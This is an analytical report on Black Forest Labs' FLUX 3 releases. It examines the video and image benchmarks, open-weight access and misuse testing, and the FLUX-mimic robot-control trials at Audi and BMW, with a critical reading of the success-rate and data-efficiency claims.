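| FLUX 3 Video | Generating and editing video and audio | API and private access to the weights |
| FLUX 3 Image | Generating and editing images | API and private access to the weights |
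| FLUX 3 Action, with FLUX-mimic | Predicting robot actions | Selected research and commercial partners, starting with mimic |
| FLUX 3 Dev | Video, audio, images and action prediction | Open weights |

Under private access, BFL gives a company the model's weights by agreement, without releasing them to the public. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) describes such an arrangement for BFL's newest image model. Customers can license the weights, train the model further on their own products or visual style, and run it on their own computers.

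FLUX 3 Dev was the most ambitious of the four. Earlier Dev models handled only images, but this one was meant to be the general network behind both content creation and robot control. It was also the last due for release. VentureBeat called the delay disappointing because open weights had done so much for FLUX's popularity, and noted that BFL had announced no licence, parameter count or hardware requirements for Dev. The timing was also awkward for BFL because only five weeks earlier Rombach had urged world leaders at the G7 summit to support open AI development, in a speech the company published as *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026).

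The first general release came twelve days after the announcement, with Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Video, Part 1* (2026). By early December the calendar looked like this:

| Date in 2026 | Release | What it does | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | FLUX 3 Early Access | Video with sound | By application |
| 4 August | FLUX 3 Video | Clips of up to 20 seconds from text or images | API and selected partners |
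| 22 September | FLUX 3 Action | Robot control, 7 billion parameters | Open weights |
| By 15 October | FLUX 3 Image | Image generation and editing | API and private weights, according to the July plan |
| 15 October | FLUX 3 Image Klein | Image generation and editing, 5.6 billion parameters | Open weights and API |
| 3 December | FLUX 3.1 Image | Faster image generation and editing | API, with weights under licence |

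The release date of FLUX 3 Image is approximate. BFL still listed it as a future release on 4 August, but by 15 October was comparing Klein with "the full FLUX 3 Image model".

Black Forest Labs kept to its plan for video, except that the first general release of FLUX 3 Video couldn't yet place a character from a reference clip in a new scene, an ability announced in July. It could animate a starting picture or continue a clip. The company promised that a later release would generate video from combinations of image, video and audio references.

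In July, Black Forest Labs planned to offer action prediction for robot control only to selected partners. Two months later, it let anyone download the weights and code of FLUX 3 Action.

FLUX 3 Dev had not appeared by 3 December. The two open models cover parts of what BFL promised. Klein makes images, and FLUX 3 Action predicts video together with a robot's movements, but neither is the general network for video, sound, images and action. VentureBeat reported in July that open-weight versions would arrive "later this year", so BFL hasn't broken its promise yet. Until Dev arrives, outside researchers can study models derived from the FLUX 3 backbone but can't download the backbone itself, which makes it harder for them to check what the network learned from video before BFL adapted it for robots.

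BFL has only partly kept its promise of further technical details. The fullest account is the report that came with FLUX 3 Action, in which BFL describes how it turned the backbone into a robot model, from pretraining to the methods that make it run faster. The paper by Chisari and colleagues adds some detail on how Self-Flow was used to train FLUX 3. The release posts give the sizes of Klein and FLUX 3 Action, but not of the main FLUX 3 network.

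Black Forest Labs has also published few details about its evaluations. In July, VentureBeat expected full benchmark results and methodology once the model became generally available. With the August release, the company published a new chart of ratings from an internal evaluation, but didn't say how many people had rated the clips.

### An extension or a change of direction

Andreessen Horowitz's *Investing in Black Forest Labs*, which explains the firm's seed investment, lists entertainment, education, product design and scientific visualisation as fields that visual models could transform. It presents BFL as a company that would make powerful open models available to developers and researchers, not as a robotics company.

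By May 2026, Black Forest Labs described itself on its website as "the frontier AI research lab for visual intelligence". It wrote there about advancing how people see and understand the world, and named individual artists and businesses as its users. The page may already have been out of date, because it listed about 50 staff, while Rombach told the G7 leaders in June that the company had 90.

In the same speech, he said that BFL develops "world models". The company's public products were still image generators, so he was describing work that customers hadn't seen. Five weeks later, the FLUX 3 announcement included "Real World Models" in its title, and BFL now described its mission as building models that act as well as perceive and predict. In September, the company defined visual intelligence to include acting in the visual world.

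The company has kept the name of its goal but widened what it covers, which makes the move into robotics look more continuous than it was. BFL's claim that robotics extends its roadmap is fair for the research, because the Self-Flow paper already included a robot test and the same backbone now supports both video and robot models. But a carmaker that wants a robot to fit cables is a very different customer from a designer who wants a picture, and BFL's early descriptions of its business mention only customers like the designer.

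Outside observers mostly described Black Forest Labs (BFL) as expanding into new fields. A Chinese newswire report, Eastmoney's *Black Forest Labs推出机器人模型 进军物理AI领域* (2026), has a headline about BFL entering physical AI and describes a business growing out of photorealistic image generation. Air Street, an investor in BFL, headed its commentary "from video generation to robot control" and argued that a network which already encodes how objects behave would spare small robotics teams much of their data collection. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) described more continuity, presenting BFL as a research business whose ambitions had always been broader than the viral pictures that made FLUX famous.

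Black Forest Labs is still in the image business. It aims its newest release, FLUX 3.1 Image, at high-volume creative work, online shops, film and media studios, and companies that want a customised image model, and it lists no robotics uses for the model.

Another reason VentureBeat was sceptical of the new language was that BFL's competitors use it too. Google makes almost the same claim about its video model Gemini Omni, saying it has an intuitive understanding of gravity and other forces. VentureBeat wrote that, when FLUX 3 launched, neither company had published a benchmark that measures physical understanding.

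## FLUX 3 as a video and image product

There is no published benchmark of physical understanding, so most of the public evidence about FLUX 3's video comes from people who watched two clips and picked one. Those votes measure how good the model is at making media, which is what Black Forest Labs (BFL) mainly sells, but not how accurately it predicts physical details such as how far a pushed cup slides.

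### What customers can make

The version of FLUX 3 Video that Black Forest Labs put on general sale on 4 August 2026 makes clips of up to 20 seconds, with sound, at 720p. Customers can also get 1080p, but software adds the extra resolution by enlarging the picture (upscaling).

FLUX 3 can generate a clip from a line of text. Users can also supply the first frame, the last frame, or several keyframes, which are still pictures placed at chosen points in the clip. For example, a user could supply a first frame of a cup at the edge of a table and a last frame of its pieces on the floor, and FLUX 3 would generate the fall. A clip can cut between several shots and camera angles, and its characters can speak more than a dozen languages with matching lip movements.

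The model can also continue existing footage. It accepts up to four seconds of video with its soundtrack, plus an instruction about what should happen next, and carries on the movement, camera work and dialogue.

Draft mode produces a quick, cheap preview. If the user likes it, FLUX 3 renders the clip at full quality with the same subjects, composition and motion. This can save money because users often discard several attempts before they get a clip they want. On Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, three leading rivals cost $6 to $9.07 per minute in late August. At those prices, ten discarded 20-second clips would cost about $20 to $30.

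These features were competitive in August but soon became common. By mid-November, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), buyers expected generated sound, and standard clips ran 15 to 30 seconds.

### BFL's own preference tests

For its July announcement, Black Forest Labs compared FLUX 3 with eight other video models. Each model made 10-second clips at 720p, with sound, from text prompts, and people chose between a FLUX 3 clip and a rival's. The results are easier to compare with public rankings after conversion to Elo, a rating system from chess. If p is the share of comparisons that one model wins, its lead in Elo points is:

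lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A model that wins 52% of comparisons has an Elo lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.52 / 0.48), or about 14 points. At 77% the lead is about 210 points.

| Rival | Developer | Share preferring FLUX 3 | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 52% | 14 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Google | 52% | 14 |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | Alibaba | 57% | 49 |
| Happy Horse v1 | Alibaba | 59% | 63 |
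| Kling v3 Pro | Kling AI | 60% | 70 |
| Grok Imagine Video | SpaceXAI | 69% | 139 |
| Gen-4.5 | Runway | 77% | 210 |
| Ray 3.2 | Luma AI | 93% | 449 |

In raters' comparisons, FLUX 3 was far ahead of Runway's and Luma's models but barely ahead of the two best rivals. A lead of 52% to 48% could be due to chance. It takes about 2,400 independent comparisons with one rival to clearly distinguish that result from a tie, and BFL didn't publish how many it ran.

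The clips had sound, so viewers were voting on both the picture and the soundtrack. BFL considered FLUX 3 particularly good at facial expressions, matching sounds to physical events and speaking several languages. A viewer might therefore choose its clip for the voices even if the movement looked better in the other clip.

Black Forest Labs published a new internal evaluation with the August release, this time testing the released model. FLUX 3 Video ranked first in text-to-video with 1,135 points, by what the company calls "a solid margin". In image-to-video, it tied with Seedance 2.0 and beat the other models. The tie doesn't quite support the company's statement in the release post that raters preferred FLUX 3 for both tasks.

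The Elo score of 1,135 means little outside BFL's test. Differences in Elo scores correspond to win rates, but the scale's starting point is arbitrary, so the same model can score 1,135 in one ranking and 1,494 in another.

### Outside rankings

Arena, a website where visitors vote on anonymous outputs, is the best independent check. In early September, BFL ranked fourth on Arena's *text to video* list with 1,494 points. The table lists the best entry from each of several companies and the share of votes FLUX 3 Video should win against it, calculated from the difference in points.

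| Place | Company | Elo, with margin of error | Expected share for FLUX 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,515 ± 15 | 47% |
| 3 | Alibaba | 1,494 ± 19 | 50% |
| 4 | Black Forest Labs | 1,494 ± 17 | – |
| 5 | SpaceXAI | 1,491 ± 19 | 50% |
| 6 | ByteDance | 1,482 ± 12 | 52% |
| 8 | MiniMax | 1,462 ± 10 | 55% |
| 11 | OpenAI | 1,367 ± 7 | 68% |
| 27 | Runway | 1,224 ± 9 | 83% |
| 28 | Kling AI | 1,219 ± 17 | 83% |
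| 31 | Luma AI | 1,205 ± 22 | 84% |

FLUX 3's Arena rating rested on only 1,290 votes, so its true rank could have been anywhere from first to seventh. Within that uncertainty, Arena's voters largely agreed with BFL's raters, putting FLUX 3 slightly ahead of ByteDance and far ahead of Runway and Luma. They also put two Google entries slightly ahead of FLUX 3, whereas BFL's test put FLUX 3 slightly ahead of Google's Gemini Omni Flash, but both differences are too small to settle the order.

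Kling is the exception. FLUX 3 won only 60% of comparisons with Kling v3 Pro in BFL's test, but its expected win rate against Kling's best entry on Arena is 83%. Different prompts or a different Kling model could explain some of the gap, but BFL's test doesn't seem to have favored FLUX 3 in this case.

FLUX 3 Video, BFL's first public video model, joined the leading group, a considerable achievement for a company of about 100 people. It wasn't clearly the best, though, and places in this ranking change quickly. On 7 September, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on Arena's rankings, announced that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 had entered the top three for video. Ten weeks later, IT之家 listed it in eighth place, behind two versions of Seedance. Wan 3.0 was level with FLUX 3 in September, so BFL's rank that month is a poor guide to its rank by December.

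FLUX 3 also competes with open-weight models, which anyone can download. One is MiniMax's H3, which ranks eighth on Arena. FLUX 3 Video would be expected to beat it in only 55% of comparisons. In Artificial Analysis's August ranking of clips made from a starting picture, H3 was within the margin of error of Seedance 2.0, the model FLUX 3 tied with in BFL's own test of that task. By 25 November, Artificial Analysis's *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* listed six downloadable video models, none from BFL. FLUX 3 Dev, the open-weight version BFL has promised, will therefore compete with good models that developers already use.

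### Three image releases in two months

BFL was further behind in still images, the business it was founded on. On 29 September, shortly before FLUX 3 Image came out, its highest-ranked model on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* was FLUX.2 [flex], in 22nd place with 1,027 points. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst was first with 1,195. With that gap, raters would choose OpenAI's picture about 72% of the time. BFL did worse on Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, where its best model was 35th. These rankings rely mainly on a recruited panel, so enthusiasts voting for a favourite can skew them less than they could on an open website.

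FLUX 3 Image followed in the first half of October, and the smaller FLUX 3 Image Klein on 15 October. Klein has 5.6 billion parameters. It can combine up to ten reference pictures and make images at up to 4K. Users can draw a box to choose where an object goes or to limit an edit to one area.

In internal tests by Black Forest Labs (BFL), Klein scored 91 Elo points higher than FLUX.2 [klein] 9B at generating images from text and 70 points higher at editing, with 38% fewer parameters. Those leads correspond to winning about 63% and 60% of comparisons. Klein also ranked first among the models BFL tested, but these did not include GPT Image 2.5, and the only closed models were Ideogram V4.5 and BFL's own FLUX.2 [pro], which was 40th on Artificial Analysis's list in September.

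FLUX.2 [klein] 9B had 941 points for text-to-image on Artificial Analysis's September list. Adding BFL's 91-point gain gives a rough estimate of 1,032 for Klein, which would have put it around 20th. The same calculation for editing gives 1,085 points and about 16th place. Gains measured in one test don't carry over exactly to another, but Klein is probably a very good small model some way below the best large ones.

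Klein's size matters most to people who want to run it themselves. At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the image generator needs 11.2 GB of memory. Storing each parameter in one byte halves that. A compressed version runs on graphics cards with as little as 8 GB, so an ordinary gaming computer can run it.

BFL offers a base version, meant for further training, and a faster distilled version, trained to reproduce the output of a slower model. The base version takes 50 steps to turn noise into a picture and the distilled version takes 16, which cuts the time for a one-megapixel picture from 1.7 seconds to 0.55 on NVIDIA's GB300, a data-centre chip. On an RTX 4070, a consumer card, the distilled version takes just under 9 seconds.

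FLUX 3.1 Image, released on 3 December, is built for speed. It has a fast mode for large volumes and a quality mode for lettering, fine detail and consistency across reference pictures. The table gives times and prices for one-megapixel images made through BFL's API.

| Model | Picture from text | Edit | Price per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 4.54 s | 7.18 s | From $9 |
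| FLUX 3.1 Image, fast | 2.7 s | 4.0 s | $15 |
| FLUX 3.1 Image, quality | 3.2 s | 4.5 s | $30 |

Black Forest Labs calls FLUX 3.1 the fastest frontier image model in the world. It also advertises 16-megapixel pictures in under 15 seconds, though its chart shows 13.0 to 20.5 seconds, depending on the mode and task. Speed comparisons between companies also need some care. For the Klein release, BFL timed its own model on its servers but timed rivals' models from the customer's end, which adds network delays to the rivals' figures.

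The new model also lets users brush over part of a picture and describe a change. Only the pixels under the brush can change, so a shop could recolour a chair's seat without altering the room around it. This addresses a common complaint that asking an image generator for a different jacket may also change the person's face.

According to BFL, FLUX 3.1 is 14 places above FLUX 3 Image in third-party Elo rankings and ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.1. The 14-place gain is hard to interpret without knowing where FLUX 3 Image ranked, because the gaps between places vary. On the September list, 26th place was 19 points above 40th, while first place was 116 points above 15th. The comparison with Google is more useful because Nano Banana 2 was sixth for text-to-image in September. If version 2.1 is at least as good, FLUX 3.1 has brought BFL much closer to the top than it was two months earlier.

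FLUX 3 is also cheap for its apparent quality. In September, Artificial Analysis listed GPT Image 2.5 at about $211 per 1,000 images and Nano Banana 2 at $67. But Meta's Muse Image, ranked one place below Nano Banana 2, was also cheap, at $10.

### The claim that video improves still images

Black Forest Labs credits Klein's quality partly to what FLUX 3 learned from video and sound. A model trained on many videos of falling cups might, for instance, draw a falling cup at a more believable angle, with the coffee in the right place. But BFL hasn't published a comparison that separates this effect from the other changes since FLUX.2.

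*Does Hearing Help Seeing?*, a related experiment, offers some encouraging evidence. It compares a video model trained with sound to one trained without it, and concludes that sound improves the video. The model trained with sound joins the early layers of two pretrained networks, one for video and one for audio, to shared layers where every piece of video can exchange information with every piece of sound. It learns to predict both by flow matching. In one example, a person fires a handgun, and the gun jerks much too far in the clip from the model trained without sound but moves more moderately in the other.

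This supports BFL's view that different kinds of data can inform each other. But sound and video record the same event over the same seconds, so a bang can help the network time a recoil. A still picture has no soundtrack or next frame, so any benefit would have to come from general knowledge the network acquired elsewhere, and the handgun experiment doesn't test for that.

### Misuse testing and open weights

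FLUX 3 Video can animate photographs and generate speech, so people could also use it to make abusive material. Before releasing it, Black Forest Labs had an outside company, Cinder, help test the model's safeguards across all the kinds of input and output it supports. The tests covered sexual images of people who haven't consented and child sexual abuse material. BFL's post describes the scope of the tests but gives no results, so outsiders can't tell how often the safeguards failed.

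Cinder also tested both versions of Image Klein. According to Move the Needle, BFL filters its training data and gives its models targeted safety training.

Open weights weaken some of these protections. When customers use a model through an API, the company running it can check their requests, block outputs, close accounts, and fix the safeguards for everyone if someone finds a way around them. Once people have downloaded the weights, BFL can't do any of this for their copies, and it can't recall them.

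Users can also undo a model's safety training by training it further. The base version of Klein is meant for people to train on their own pictures, and tools for doing so were ready on the day of release. Most will use them for a product range or a drawing style. Filtering the original data should be somewhat harder to undo, because a user would first have to teach the model what it never learned. Cinder tested the versions BFL released, so its results don't cover versions that users train further.

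How FLUX is used depends heavily on who deploys it. Its addition to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, led to what Move the Needle describes as a wave of surreal and sometimes controversial images. So far BFL has not made the weights of FLUX 3 Video generally available. With FLUX 3 Dev, it would do so for a model that generates video and speech.

In return, developers can keep confidential pictures on their own machines and adapt the model without asking BFL. But they also take on work that the API would do for them. BFL's documentation recommends a tool that expands short prompts into the detailed descriptions Klein was trained on. The hosted version also adds a separate system for protecting the unedited parts of a picture. Someone who downloads only the weights may therefore get worse results than BFL's demonstrations suggest.

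### Customers and income

BFL reaches most of the public through other companies' software. Move the Needle reports that BFL names Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among the platforms building on its models. It also cites a June case study in which BFL said the creative marketplace Envato had generated more than 51 million images with FLUX, roughly a quarter of Envato's total.

Two of those customers, Microsoft and Meta, also compete with Black Forest Labs. In September, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 ranked fifth on Artificial Analysis's text-to-image list and Meta's Muse Image ranked seventh, both well above any FLUX model. Companies that can build image generators this good have less need to buy one, even if they continue to offer FLUX alongside their own.

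At $30 per 1,000 images, the price Artificial Analysis listed for FLUX.2 [pro], Envato's 51 million images would earn Black Forest Labs about $1.5 million, though Envato may well have paid a different rate. The company has raised more than $450 million, so it needs either far larger volumes or customers who pay for something besides individual images.

BFL's clearest answer to its competitors is to license FLUX weights privately, with help from its engineers. A retailer with a large catalogue might find a model trained on its own products more useful than one that ranks a few places higher. OpenAI's and Google's leading image models don't have open weights, so a retailer that wants this control has fewer suppliers to choose from. Open models such as Klein can also attract customers to the larger ones, although some customers will need only the downloadable model.

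Four of the five FLUX 3 models that BFL had made generally available by early December generate media: Video, Image, Image Klein and 3.1 Image. The fifth, FLUX 3 Action, is for robots, and BFL released it as a download instead of selling access through the API. BFL and mimic also supply another robot model, FLUX-mimic, to selected industrial partners. Robot models are a much larger part of BFL's research and publicity than of the products it sells.

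## FLUX-mimic: using the video model to control factory robots

For FLUX-mimic, Black Forest Labs (BFL) supplied the video backbone, and mimic supplied robot data, an action module and the hardware. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026), mimic grew out of ETH Zurich's Soft Robotics Lab in 2024 and makes dexterous hands that fit ordinary robot arms. Audi and BMW have tried FLUX-mimic on factory tasks, and these trials are the best evidence so far that the FLUX 3 backbone is useful for anything besides media.

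### One control cycle

One job in the BMW tests is to pick soft foam covers from a bin and set them in a row of slots, yellow side down. With the settings in the mimic and BMW paper by Chisari and colleagues, the software repeats the following cycle about twice a second.

1. The backbone receives the instruction and five recent camera frames, a fifth of a second apart. In place of the next eight frames, which would cover 1.6 seconds, it receives noise.
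2. The backbone processes all of this once, in a single denoising step. As video the result would be a blur, but each layer has by then computed features that reflect what is likely to happen next.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from 20 random movements. It reads the backbone's features layer by layer, along with the robot's current state, and removes the noise from the movements. The result is an action chunk, here about 1.3 seconds of motion.
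4. The robot carries out the first eight movements, roughly half a second's worth, while the software prepares the next chunk from newer frames.

The system is fast enough to control a robot because it never renders the video it predicts. According to Black Forest Labs, the backbone takes less than 80 milliseconds on one RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, and the whole system reacts in 101 milliseconds. That leaves a little over 20 milliseconds for the cameras, the action expert and the signals to the motors.

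A robot can still take longer than 101 milliseconds to respond to an unexpected event. Assuming the model receives one set of camera frames per chunk, a cover that slips just after one set is captured won't appear slipped until the next set, half a second later. With the BMW settings, the worst-case response time is about 0.63 seconds. That is fast enough for handling a foam cover but slow for catching a falling object.

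A robot that reacts quickly can still take a long time to finish a job. All About Industries' *ETH Spin-Off Brings AI-Assisted Fine Motor Skills to Audi Production* cites the 101-millisecond reaction time as a reason why FLUX-mimic meets the cycle times of modern production lines, but a line's cycle time is the time it allows for a complete job.

### Training on video and movements together

FLUX-mimic starts from a FLUX 3 backbone that has trained on web video and on video of industrial tasks. The team then trains the backbone and the action expert together on robot demonstrations, with this loss:

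L = L_action + λ·L_video

Both terms are flow matching losses. L_action measures the error on the robot's movements, and L_video measures the error on the future frames. The weight λ is 1 in every standard run of the BMW study, so the two losses have equal weight.

Suppose the action error is 0.30 and the video error is 0.40, for a total of 0.70. A change to the backbone that lowers the action error by 0.05 but raises the video error by 0.10 would increase the total to 0.75, so training discourages it. With λ = 0, the same change would lower the total, and the backbone could gradually lose its ability to predict video as it fits a small set of demonstrations. Chisari and colleagues also set the backbone's learning rate to one third of the action expert's, so the backbone's weights change more slowly.

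During training, the software samples the noise levels for the frames and the movements independently, and samples high levels more often. This matches how the robot runs after training, when the future frames are pure noise and the action expert can use only what the backbone infers from the recent past.

### The earlier system, mimic-video

FLUX-mimic's design comes from mimic-video, a December 2025 system by Pai and colleagues. The backbone of mimic-video was Cosmos-Predict2, an open NVIDIA model with 2 billion parameters. The team trained this model further on robot video, froze it, and trained an action decoder that read features from one of its layers. FLUX-mimic instead reads features from many layers and normally keeps training the backbone.

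Pai and colleagues first asked how much of robot control is prediction. In simulation, they gave the decoder features from recordings of successful attempts instead of from the model's own predictions. The robot then succeeded nearly every time, even with a backbone that had no extra training on robot video. This suggests that turning a correct prediction into movements is easy, and that most failures came from wrong predictions. That is good news for BFL, because it implies that better video models should lead to better robots.

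However, the average success rate across four simulated tasks was highest, at 46.9%, when the predicted future frames were still pure noise. The researchers suspect that finished predictions contain kinds of mistakes that were absent from the decoder's training data, which was real video with added noise. Some tasks benefited from partly denoised frames, and picking the best noise level for each task raised the average to 56.3%.

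The often-repeated claim of tenfold data efficiency comes from this paper too. It compares mimic-video with a model that imitates π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the company Physical Intelligence. Both models had the same action decoder and the same robot data, so the main difference was whether the backbone had been trained on video or on images and text. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, mimic-video matched the comparison model's best success rate with a tenth of the demonstrations. With one demonstration per task instead of 50, mimic-video succeeded 77% of the time.

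This comparison isolates the effect of the backbone better than any later test of FLUX-mimic. But it did not use the released π0.5 as its baseline, which was trained on far more robot data. The best fine-tuned model in the paper's LIBERO table also scored 96.9%, compared with 93.9% for mimic-video. The tenfold reduction in data applies only to the action decoder.

In the real-robot tests, demonstrations were again scarce compared with video. Each mimic-video decoder trained on roughly two hours of demonstrations, while the backbone trained on a broader 200-hour collection. On a two-armed robot with mimic's hands, mimic-video succeeded in 72% of attempts at a packing task and 93% of attempts at handing over a package. A specialised policy with extra wrist cameras succeeded in 42.6% and 74.1%, respectively.

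### The July preview

For the launch of FLUX-mimic, mimic tested a preview version on soft-part kitting (sorting soft parts into the right places for assembly). Air Street, an investor in Black Forest Labs, reported that FLUX-mimic succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 55% for a version of π0.5 adapted with the same mix of data and 70% for a policy trained heavily on that one task.

BFL's robot benchmark chart shows each model's median success rate over 20 trials. The percentages would also match 19 successes out of 20 for FLUX-mimic, 11 for π0.5 and 14 for the specialised policy. If those are the actual counts, FLUX-mimic's lead over π0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the specialised policy is only five successes and is less certain.

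All About Industries repeats mimic's description of the 95% result as "out of the box", which means that mimic did no additional training for that single task. The general training mix may well have included the task, so it wasn't necessarily new to the model.

According to Black Forest Labs, FLUX-mimic did better than earlier VLAs even when mimic froze its backbone and trained only the action decoder. Air Street notes that π0.5 didn't complete the task once with its own backbone frozen. A frozen backbone can't learn from the demonstrations, so FLUX-mimic's backbone must already have contained useful information about handling objects.

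That information may have come only partly from general web video, because BFL had already prepared this backbone for robotics with footage of people and robots handling objects. Image-and-text backbones can still be useful for control, despite the zero for π0.5. In the mimic-video study, the π0.5-style model reached 85.9% on LIBERO with a decoder that couldn't alter its backbone. That backbone had first learned to predict robot actions, which seems to be the preparation it needed.

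BFL also points to FLUX-mimic's ability to recover from mistakes, such as trying again after a missed grasp and finishing the job. BFL argues that no set of demonstrations covers every possible failure, so this ability has to come from a model of how the world behaves. A simpler explanation is that the scene often looks much the same after a missed grasp, so a robot that checks its cameras twice a second will reach for the part again. The demonstrations may also contain recoveries, since human operators miss grasps too. To support its explanation, BFL would have to show recoveries from failures that were not in the training data.

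### Testing and deployment at Audi

BFL describes the robots running FLUX-mimic as "tested and deployed at Audi". The tasks it lists are kitting, fitting electronic control units into tight fixtures, assembling components, and handling seals and cables. To most people in manufacturing, deployment means that production depends on the robot, while a test can be a robot attempting a real task as engineers watch. There is much less public evidence of deployment in this sense than of testing.

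Christoph Schneider of the Audi Production Lab says in the launch statement that Audi "has been testing and deploying FLUX-mimic" and that the robots solved soft-part tasks conventional robots couldn't do. Journalists interpreted this differently. Salivio (2026), in *Mimic Robotics launches FLUX-mimic with Audi tests*, wrote that Audi had moved beyond evaluation, but also that it was using the project to assess which tasks it could automate. All About Industries printed a picture of the system working on car doors and treated Audi's use as proof that FLUX-mimic was more than a lab study.

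mimic's own co-founder was more cautious. In Robotics 24/7's *mimic robotics introduces FLUX-mimic, bringing frontier Video-Action Models to Audi factory floor* (2026), Stephan-Daniel Gravert lists what Audi's factories demand, including reliability in continuous operation, and adds that "we want to prove" FLUX-mimic can meet those demands on real production lines. People don't usually talk that way about something they have already proved.

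The Production Lab's role supports the same conclusion. Audi describes the lab as a place to test ideas too risky for series production, where processes have to be extremely stable. The lab has just over 20 employees, works close to the factory floor, and aims to take ideas from a first proof of concept to round-the-clock production. Its head, Henning Löser, says that 999 of 1,000 attempts might fail. Audi evaluated one production concept in detail before deciding that it wouldn't add enough value. Löser says the lab's current projects include robots that people teach instead of program, but he doesn't mention mimic.

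FLUX-mimic has therefore handled real Audi parts under conditions close to production, and Audi is pleased with what it saw. None of the July accounts includes the number of robots, how many parts they handled, the time per part or how often a person had to step in. There is good evidence that the system was tested, but without these figures "deployed" could mean anything from a trial cell to a working production line.

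### The BMW study

The November paper by Chisari and colleagues gives the kind of detail that is missing for Audi. The researchers work for either mimic, which supplies the system, or its customer BMW, so they are not neutral, but they do report results that are unflattering to FLUX-mimic.

The team collected 295.8 hours of recordings covering 31 industrial tasks, in 55,217 episodes averaging about 19 seconds. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that nearly 77 hours came from cameras worn by people as they handled parts, and that 11 of the tasks had no robot demonstrations. The remaining 219 hours or so presumably show operators guiding robots.

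For the evaluation, the researchers chose four tasks with car parts. The robot had to mount a control unit on an aluminium bracket, insert a control unit into a rigid fixture, sort foam covers, and clip a cable into three holders on a door panel. They used two platforms at different locations, one with Franka arms and dexterous hands, and the other with Trossen arms and simple grippers.

The team compared FLUX-mimic with the released version of π0.5, which they trained further on the benchmark tasks, and with a set of policies each trained on a single task. The table shows how many times the robot completed the whole task. The averages weight each task equally.

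| Platform and task | FLUX-mimic | Single-task policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, mounting a control unit | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Franka, fixture insertion | 17 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Franka, foam covers | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Franka, cable routing | 11 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| **Franka average** | **82.8%** | **52.6%** | **27.6%** |
| Trossen, mounting a control unit | 10 of 20 | – | 12 of 20 |
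| Trossen, fixture insertion | 14 of 20 | – | 12 of 20 |
| **Trossen average** | **60%** | **–** | **60%** |

On the Franka arms, FLUX-mimic has a large lead on three tasks but almost none on the fourth, cable routing. This is the kind of flexible-part work that mimic and Audi emphasise, and securing one section of a cable can shift the next. FLUX-mimic failed in more than a third of its 18 attempts and succeeded only once more than a policy without any video pretraining.

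The scoring gave no credit for partial completion. On the mounting task, π0.5 regularly placed the metal piece and picked up the control unit, but it never managed the precise final insertion, so it scored zero. The researchers stopped a run if the robot was stuck on one stage for 30 seconds, but otherwise a slow success counted as much as a quick one.

The comparison with π0.5 depends heavily on the robot. Across the two control-unit tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts with the Franka hands and 24 of 40 with the Trossen grippers, while FLUX-mimic succeeded in 34 and 24. Chisari and colleagues suggest that π0.5 transfers poorly to dexterous hands because it learned mainly from robots with grippers. They also had to give it a new, untrained connection to the hands' larger set of movements. The gap between 82.8% and 27.6% therefore reflects π0.5's unfamiliarity with the hands as well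 as the quality of the two backbones. With the grippers, which suited π0.5 better, FLUX-mimic had no overall advantage, despite its industrial training data.

### The value of predicting video during training

The same paper tests whether including L_video improves performance. The researchers trained two versions of FLUX-mimic from the same pretrained backbone, one with the full loss and one with λ = 0, which learned only from the movements. On the foam covers, the full version completed all 20 attempts and the λ = 0 version completed 13 of 20. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, but it comes from a single task.

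Without the video loss, FLUX-mimic did no better than its competitors, which completed 14 and 15 of 20 attempts at the same task. The action-only version had the same video pretraining as the full one, so pretraining alone was evidently not enough. Most likely, the backbone's features deteriorate when the model is trained only on movements. That would also fit the July test, in which a frozen backbone, whose features can't deteriorate, did well.

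This result is better evidence of what a video model has learned than the headline success rates are, because it links control to prediction within a single design, with the backbone and the demonstrations held constant. But it covers only how well the model predicts the job done properly, not how well it predicts what would follow from a badly aimed movement.

### How much data FLUX-mimic saves

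According to Robotics 24/7, mimic said at the launch that it could adapt FLUX-mimic to a task with as little as 30 minutes of robot data, depending on difficulty, while earlier approaches needed 30 hours or more. The BMW paper includes a careful test of a more modest claim.

Chisari and colleagues trained all three kinds of policy on the foam-cover task with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours of demonstrations. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, and every method received the same recordings. They then ran 40 attempts with each trained policy.

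After one hour, FLUX-mimic completed 45% of its attempts, compared with 7.5% for the single-task policy and 2.5% for π0.5. After two hours FLUX-mimic reached 77.5%, and after eight hours 95%. With the full 32 hours it scored 92.5%, compared with 82.5% for π0.5 and 70% for the single-task policy.

FLUX-mimic thus did better with a quarter of the demonstrations than either competitor did with all of them. It needed only two hours of demonstrations to match what the single-task policy achieved with 32. These four- to sixteenfold reductions in data are consistent with the tenfold figure from mimic-video. The results give little support to the 30-minute claim, at least for this task, because with an hour of data FLUX-mimic still failed more often than it succeeded.

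The 77.5% success rate comes from 31 successes in 40 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 88%. At 32 hours, FLUX-mimic led π0.5 by 37 successes to 33, which is too close to show a real difference. FLUX-mimic's advantage is clear when demonstrations are scarce but may disappear when there are many.

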